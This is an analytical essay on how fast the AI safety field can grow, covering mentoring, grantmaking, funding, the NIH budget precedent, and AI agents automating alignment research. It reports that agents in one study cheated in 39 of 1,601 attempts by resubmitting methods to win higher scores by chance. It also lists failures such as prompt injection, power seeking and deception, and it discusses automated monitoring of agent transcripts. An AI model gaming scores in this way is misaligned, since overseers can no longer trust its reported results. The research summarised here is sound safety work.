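Fellowships partly solve this problem. Donors pay for the training, and mentors see how someone works before deciding whether to hire them. Over 35% of Anthropic's past fellows later worked there full time. Some of Teichman's interviewees thought three months was too short to tell whether a fellow could work independently. MATS offers some fellows another 6 to 12 months, which helps but takes more of the mentors' time. Other interviewees suggested four-week trials, which could assess four or five times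 as many people but would produce less research.

Other surveys of employers largely agree with Teichman's. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that employers mainly struggle to find people who can lead work independently and care deeply about AI risk. BlueDot, which runs introductory courses, surveyed policy and communications organisations as well as technical ones. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) covers 38 people at leading organisations. When asked how applicants could improve their skills, they most often mentioned BlueDot's courses, followed by the Talos Fellowship, which prepares people for European AI policy, and MATS.

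These surveys are less independent than they look, because they probably reached some of the same organisations, and BlueDot and MATS both run training programmes. Employers in almost any field would also prefer experienced staff. But a shortage of experienced staff in AI safety is believable, because the field had perhaps 100 technical researchers in 2016, so few people can have ten years' experience in it.

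### How fast can mentoring expand the field?

Suppose each senior researcher can supervise three juniors, and a junior needs four years to become senior. A field with 100 seniors can then have 300 juniors. Four years later all 400 are senior and can supervise 1,200 new juniors, so the field can grow from 400 people to 1,600. At that rate it quadruples every four years, growing 41% a year.

More generally, if each senior supervises m juniors, training takes T years, and a share a of all staff leave each year, the fastest rate at which the field can keep growing is

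growth = (1 + m)^(1/T) × (1 − a) − 1

| Juniors per senior | Years to become senior | Growth if nobody leaves | Growth if 10% leave each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 | 26% | 13% |
| 2 | 4 | 32% | 18% |
| 3 | 4 | 41% | 27% |
| 3 | 6 | 26% | 13% |
| 5 | 4 | 57% | 41% |
| 3 | 2 | 100% | 80% |

If the average senior supervises three juniors, training takes four years and 10% of staff leave each year, a field of 1,400 people could take on about 520 more in a year, 380 to expand the field and 140 to replace those who left. If the average senior supervised only 1.5 juniors, the field could take on about 320.

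The lower number may be more realistic. In a field that has grown by 25% a year without losing anyone, 41% of people have at least four years' experience, so there are 1.4 juniors for each experienced person. If only half of the experienced people supervise anyone, because the rest run organisations, do policy work or prefer to research alone, each supervisor already has about 2.9 juniors, which is close to the limit of three.

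A field can therefore grow faster if each senior supervises more juniors. In the formula, going from 1.5 to 2 juniors per senior raises growth from 13% to 18% a year if 10% of people leave each year. MATS employs research managers, who meet most fellows and mentors every week, keep projects on schedule and help with obstacles. This may be why some of its mentors need only a one-hour meeting a week. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* calls research management "a substantial bottleneck", because most people who care about AI safety would rather do research than manage it. It adds that project managers and executive coaches can do the job well without being great researchers.

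Recruiting experienced people saves even more time, since an established machine-learning researcher might need one or two years rather than four. But moving into AI safety late in a career can be hard. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience, in fields such as law, operations and consulting, who called it the most complicated career change they had made. Organisations want senior managers who have run something before and understand AI risk, but few people fit both descriptions. An organisation without a good head of operations, for example, may be unable to take on several researchers it could otherwise afford.

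The formula also leaves out universities. A professor who moves from general machine learning to AI safety can bring their doctoral students and already knows how to supervise them. If 50 professors with five students each made that move, they would add 300 people without needing mentors from existing safety organisations. Some of them would need time to learn which safety problems matter, but such moves are probably the quickest way for the field to grow beyond the rates in the table.

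### Who decides what to fund?

New organisations and posts usually need a grant, and few people have the job of choosing which to fund. The equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff investigate and recommend AI safety grants, according to a rough estimate made in about 20 minutes in March 2026.

Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, gave over $400 million to AI safety in 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. All donors together gave around $9 million in 2017. Coefficient Giving managing director Luke Muehlhauser writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that the organization expects to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from its main funding partner alone. If a funded worker costs $250,000 a year, including office space and computing, $1 billion would pay for 4,000 people, nearly three times the size of the field. Much of the money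 will go to other things, but a lack of money for salaries is clearly not what stops the field from employing a few hundred more people.

Muehlhauser says a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, enough for 120 people at the same cost per person. Without that grantmaker, he says, the money would usually go unspent for another year. Coefficient Giving often hires fewer grantmakers than it planned to, and extended an application deadline in May 2026 because too few people had applied.

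The writer Scott Alexander found this hard to believe. He could immediately name five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. He also pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another donor, hires people for a month or two to investigate organisations and then gives away millions of dollars. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop if it doesn't.

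Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation may lack money because it wants a wider range of donors, because extra money would achieve too little there, or because nobody has had time to reassess it. He also said that his new staff would spend most of their time on strategy and on finding founders for projects that don't exist yet, which takes much longer than judging applications. This explains why the work needs more people, but it doesn't fully answer Alexander, because a quick grant to a proven organisation could still be better than leaving the money idle for a year.

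Alexander had also heard that grantmakers needed about six years' experience. Muehlhauser disagreed and said recent graduates had done the job well. One reader noted that the graduates he named had all been to Harvard or Oxford, so an ordinary applicant shouldn't take too much encouragement from them. Muehlhauser also said his team could take on only so many graduates before it needed more managers, so even the people who fund new jobs are short of supervisors.

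80,000 Hours thinks the field needs dozens more grantmakers. Its advice deserves some caution because Coefficient Giving is its main funder and used to employ the article's author. When an experienced researcher becomes a grantmaker, the field also loses a potential supervisor for junior researchers.

### Computing power and pay

Computing power is a smaller obstacle for most newcomers. MATS gives each fellow $8,000 a month for it, and Anthropic gives about $15,000. At the MATS rate, three months of computing for 2,000 fellows would cost $48 million, about 5% of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI this year. A year of computing for a full-time researcher would cost $96,000 at the MATS rate and about $180,000 at Anthropic's.

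These budgets pay for experiments on existing models but not for training a leading one. Some work can only be done inside the large AI companies, whatever the budget. Teichman's interviewees gave the example of building safety methods into a company's products, where a change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions. Companies mostly fill these jobs with their own engineers, who already know the systems. Outside donors can't do much to create more of these jobs.

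AI companies also compete with nonprofits and governments for experienced people. A MATS fellow receives $5,000 a month plus housing and meals, far less than a large AI company pays an experienced researcher. When a senior researcher leaves a nonprofit for a safety team at an AI company, the field keeps a researcher, but the nonprofit may have nobody to supervise three junior researchers. Some supervision continues after such a move, since Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI staff all mentor MATS fellows. The field loses more when someone moves to work unrelated to safety. Clay roughly estimated that 4.5% of the fellows in his sample worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams.

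### What happened after the NIH budget doubled?

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) shows what can happen when fast growth ends. Its budget doubled from less than $14 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003, then stayed nearly flat. Universities had built laboratories and hired researchers because they expected more grants, but inflation then reduced what the budget could buy.

Applications for NIH research grants rose from about 24,000 in 1998 to about 46,000 in 2006, while the number funded rose only from roughly 7,600 to 9,100. The success rate was still about 30% in 2003 but fell to 20% by 2006.

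Part of the problem was that research grants last several years. Suppose every grant lasts four years and a funder's budget grows by 15% a year, which doubles it in five. New grants then take up 30% of the budget each year. When growth stops, the only money for new grants comes from grants that are ending, which were awarded when the budget was much smaller. The number of new grants falls by about a third in a single year, although the funder is spending as much as before. At NIH the number fell by less, about an eighth between 2003 and 2006, but the number of applicants was rising at the same time.

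Young scientists fared badly. A student who began a six-year doctorate in 2000, when money was plentiful, finished in 2006, when the success rate was the lowest in years. Many new doctors became postdocs, which are temporary research jobs under senior scientists, and then struggled to find permanent posts. The share of biomedical PhDs with a permanent academic post, or one that could become permanent, fell from about 34% in 1993 to 26% by the time an NIH working group reported in 2012. The average age at which scientists won their first major NIH grant rose from about 36 in 1980 to 42 in the late 2000s. Both trends began before the doubling, so it didn't cause them, but the extra money didn't reverse them either.

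AI safety could have a similar problem, because it depends heavily on one funder and most of its openings come from growth. If a field of 1,400 people grows by 25% in a year and 10% of its people leave, it has about 490 openings. If growth stops, openings fall by more than 70%, to the 140 posts that people leave, even if nobody loses their job. The field briefly experienced something like this when the FTX foundation closed in 2022.

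A fellowship takes months rather than years, so programmes could shrink much faster than American doctoral training did. Fellows with machine-learning skills would find other work more easily than most biologists could, but many of the best-paid offers would be for jobs making AI systems more capable.

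## Do AI systems that do research change what a headcount means?

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human help, now do some of the work of the people in these counts. In alignment research, they do well on problems where a benchmark can score the answer and badly on open-ended questions. A headcount is therefore a less reliable guide to how much work a field gets done than it used to be. If agents mainly assist people, it is still a reasonable guide for someone choosing a field, because a newcomer can use agents too.

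### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether agents could correct ten known faults in AI models by retraining them.

| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Carries out a harmful request wrapped in a trick prompt |
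| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction planted in a document it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Asserts, under pressure, something that conflicts with its own knowledge |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
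| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, and then five others, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The agents could read one another's results and build on them.

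The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that rose from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the gap closed across benchmarks, which is zero if the score on any benchmark doesn't improve. The scoring program also disqualified methods that significantly harmed the model's general abilities.

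The top methods reduced all ten failures, including on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. Agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of those attempts were among the reported results.

For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers $150 an hour to propose methods. Each researcher had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety (the average was 2.5 years) and had published on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception, agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the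 model's general abilities intact.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers submitted an idea once and could not test or revise it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. If 150 equally good methods each had a random scoring error of about 5 points, the top one would score about 13 points too high. Researchers at the leading AI companies might also have produced stronger ideas. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

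The researchers started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. This suggests that on similar problems, one more person with a good idea may add very little. Access to the AI model costs about $4 an hour per agent, so running five agents for 48 hours costs $960, less than the $1,200 that one human researcher would earn in eight hours. The $960 excludes the cost of the chips used for training and of the people who built and checked the benchmarks.

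### Two rejected papers

Agents did much worse when nobody gave them a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when a model's data have changed. For each question, they gave agents six days, $3,000 of access to Claude Opus 4.8 and paid computing time. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

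The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the project's collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents failed mostly because of poor judgement. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas, but they dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. In a repeat of one project, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, although it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

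Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written what they were reading. Some of the study's leaders are known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design. Still, the main runs used the same model as Chen and colleagues did, so the contrast probably reflects the type of task more than the model's ability, though the two teams also set up their agents differently.

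### Why 30,000 agents are not 30,000 researchers

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. That is about 27 times the 1,100 FTE in the main count of AI safety staff.

Most of those agents were probably not working on safety. In a sample week in July, safety received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI R&D, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven R&D. If 12% of the agents worked on safety, that would be about 3,600. An agent also doesn't represent a fixed amount of labour. One person's request can start ten agents that each search a few files, and all ten count while they run. But an agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, over four times as long as a full-time employee.

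Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that automated alignment research could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor agents notice. Shared weights and training may make agents' errors more alike than those of different people. Suppose n agents judge whether a safety method works, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. Averaging their judgements is then only as reliable as averaging this number of independent ones:

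independent judgements = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.1, 30,000 agents are equivalent to about ten independent judges, and with 0.01, about 100. The formula applies to checking and judging, not to tasks such as running 30,000 different experiments. But the proposals from Chen and colleagues' agents also show some sign of similar thinking. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach.

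Anthropic also published an index of the share of its R&D that AI performs. Mint reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas measured. The company devised the index and calculated it from its own Slack messages and documents, so outsiders can't easily check it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives it a reason to present its models as capable.

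METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides a partial outside check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which staff use mainly as an assistant. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

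### Calculating an effective headcount

An effective headcount is the number of people without AI who would get the same work done. Bloom and colleagues' "effective researchers", which are spending divided by wages, measure something different. Suppose a share h of a researcher's working time goes on tasks that still need human judgement, and AI makes the remaining tasks s times as fast. Then for N people

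effective headcount = N / (h + (1 − h) / s)

Suppose 12 hours of a researcher's 40-hour week need human judgement, and AI makes the other 28 hours of work four times as fast. Those 28 hours then take 7, so she finishes a week's work in 19 hours and can do about 2.1 times as much (40 / 19) in a full week. If the same were true of all 600 FTE at technical AI safety organisations, their effective headcount would be about 1,260.

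| Share of time needing human judgement | AI twice as fast | AI 4 times as fast | AI 12 times as fast | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,090 | 1,850 | 3,430 | 6,000 |
| 30% | 920 | 1,260 | 1,670 | 2,000 |
| 50% | 800 | 960 | 1,110 | 1,200 |
| 70% | 710 | 770 | 830 | 860 |

If half of the work needs human judgement, even AI that does the other half instantly can only double the effective headcount. This follows from Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. According to The Decoder, human review of code has already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

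Neither h nor s is easy to measure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's staff, in informal polls, put their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and an individual's gain is not the same as the whole company's. Staff were also using an unreleased model, so a researcher at a small nonprofit would probably gain less.

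Checking the AI's work also takes time. If the researcher in the example spends 6 of her 21 saved hours correcting it, her gain falls from 2.1 to 1.6 times. She may also use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before, such as making a tenth version of a chart, and these raise her output more than her contribution.

Even a real gain in labour doesn't speed up research in proportion, because experiments still need computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that AI progress would double if everyone worked about five times as fast. Anthropic's estimate implied a factor closer to 40. If progress grows as a power of labour, the guess of five gives an exponent of ln 2 / ln 5, or 0.43. A 2.1-fold gain in labour would then speed up progress by only about 40%.

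### Does AI multiply people or add to them?

A larger effective headcount doesn't necessarily make a newcomer less useful. If AI multiplies everyone's work by m, total progress under the logarithmic rule is

P = k × ln(m × N) = k × ln m + k × ln N

One more person still adds about k/N, because the newcomer also works m times as fast. The field uses up its easy problems sooner, but the ordinary headcount is still the right number to use in the 1/N rule.

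If agents that work without people do as much research as A researchers, a newcomer adds only k/(N + A). If such agents did as much safety research as the 900 people in the middle estimate, and climate research had none, the ratio of climate to AI safety researchers, counting the agents' work, would fall from 19 to just under 10.

So far AI seems mostly to multiply what human researchers can do, and METR found that people still direct most of the work at Anthropic. But on problems with good benchmarks, Chen and colleagues' results suggest that AI acts more like additional researchers, since their agents did just as well without a researcher's idea to start from. A newcomer to AI safety would do better to look for failures that nobody can measure yet than to compete with agents on the ten failures in that study.

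### AI in climate research

Climate research also has AI tools. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, can forecast the world's weather ten days ahead in under a minute on a single machine, while a conventional model needs a supercomputer. It mainly saves computing time rather than researchers' time, although a team that no longer waits for a supercomputer can test more ideas.

Weather forecasting suits AI because there are decades of past weather to learn from and each forecast can be compared with what happens a few days later. Nobody can check a projection for 2080 this way, and a model trained on the past climate may be wrong about a much warmer one. Climate modellers therefore still need to understand the physics and decide when to trust an AI model outside the conditions it was trained on.

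AI can also sort papers. In 2021 Max Callaghan, who led one of the counts of climate publications, and his colleagues used a language model to identify about 100,000 studies of climate impacts. Doing this by hand would have been a huge task for one team, but screening is a small part of the field's work. If a person needed ten minutes for each of the roughly 71,000 climate papers published in 2024, screening them all once would take about 11,800 hours, or between six and seven FTE. Many teams repeat such searches, so the total saving could be many times larger and still be small compared with 17,500 FTE.

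Nobody seems to have measured how much AI has accelerated climate research as a whole. AI safety probably gains more, because an agent can run a complete experiment inside a computer. An experiment in Chen and colleagues' study took about half an hour of training, whereas a glaciologist may have to wait a year to measure the same ice again. If, for illustration, AI made safety researchers 2.1 times as productive, as in the example above, and climate researchers 1.33 times, the ratio of effective climate researchers to effective safety researchers would fall from 19 to about 12.

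AI may speed up the development of more capable systems more than it speeds up safety research. Chen and colleagues point out that some alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them, while feedback on capabilities is easier to get. Safety research could then fall behind even as its effective headcount rose.

### Computing power and judgement

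If agents can do more of the research, funding becomes a better measure of neglect. A grant for agents buys extra work immediately, as long as computing power is available, unlike a grant for scarce researchers. At $4 an hour, one agent running all year costs about $35,000, compared with the $250,000 assumed earlier for a funded worker. The share of computing power that goes to safety then matters as well as the share of staff who work on it.

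Judging research is harder to automate than producing it. Chen and colleagues relied on AI monitors to approve the code for the 1,601 methods in their study, because checking each one for an hour would have taken one person about 40 working weeks. Anthropic monitors its own agents in a similar way. Mint reports that an automated system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reach a human. In a study by Kirgis and colleagues, automated reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but mixed the most serious ones in with minor complaints. Both papers they reviewed deserved rejection, so the study can't show whether these reviewers would recognise a good one.

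This makes the existing shortage of senior researchers more serious, since they are best able to choose the questions and judge the answers. Agents could also make it harder to train new senior researchers. Junior researchers learn by doing much of the work that agents do well, such as running experiments and fixing code. A team that can get this work done for a few dollars an hour has even less reason to train a junior, so in a few years the field could have fewer people able to judge the agents' work.
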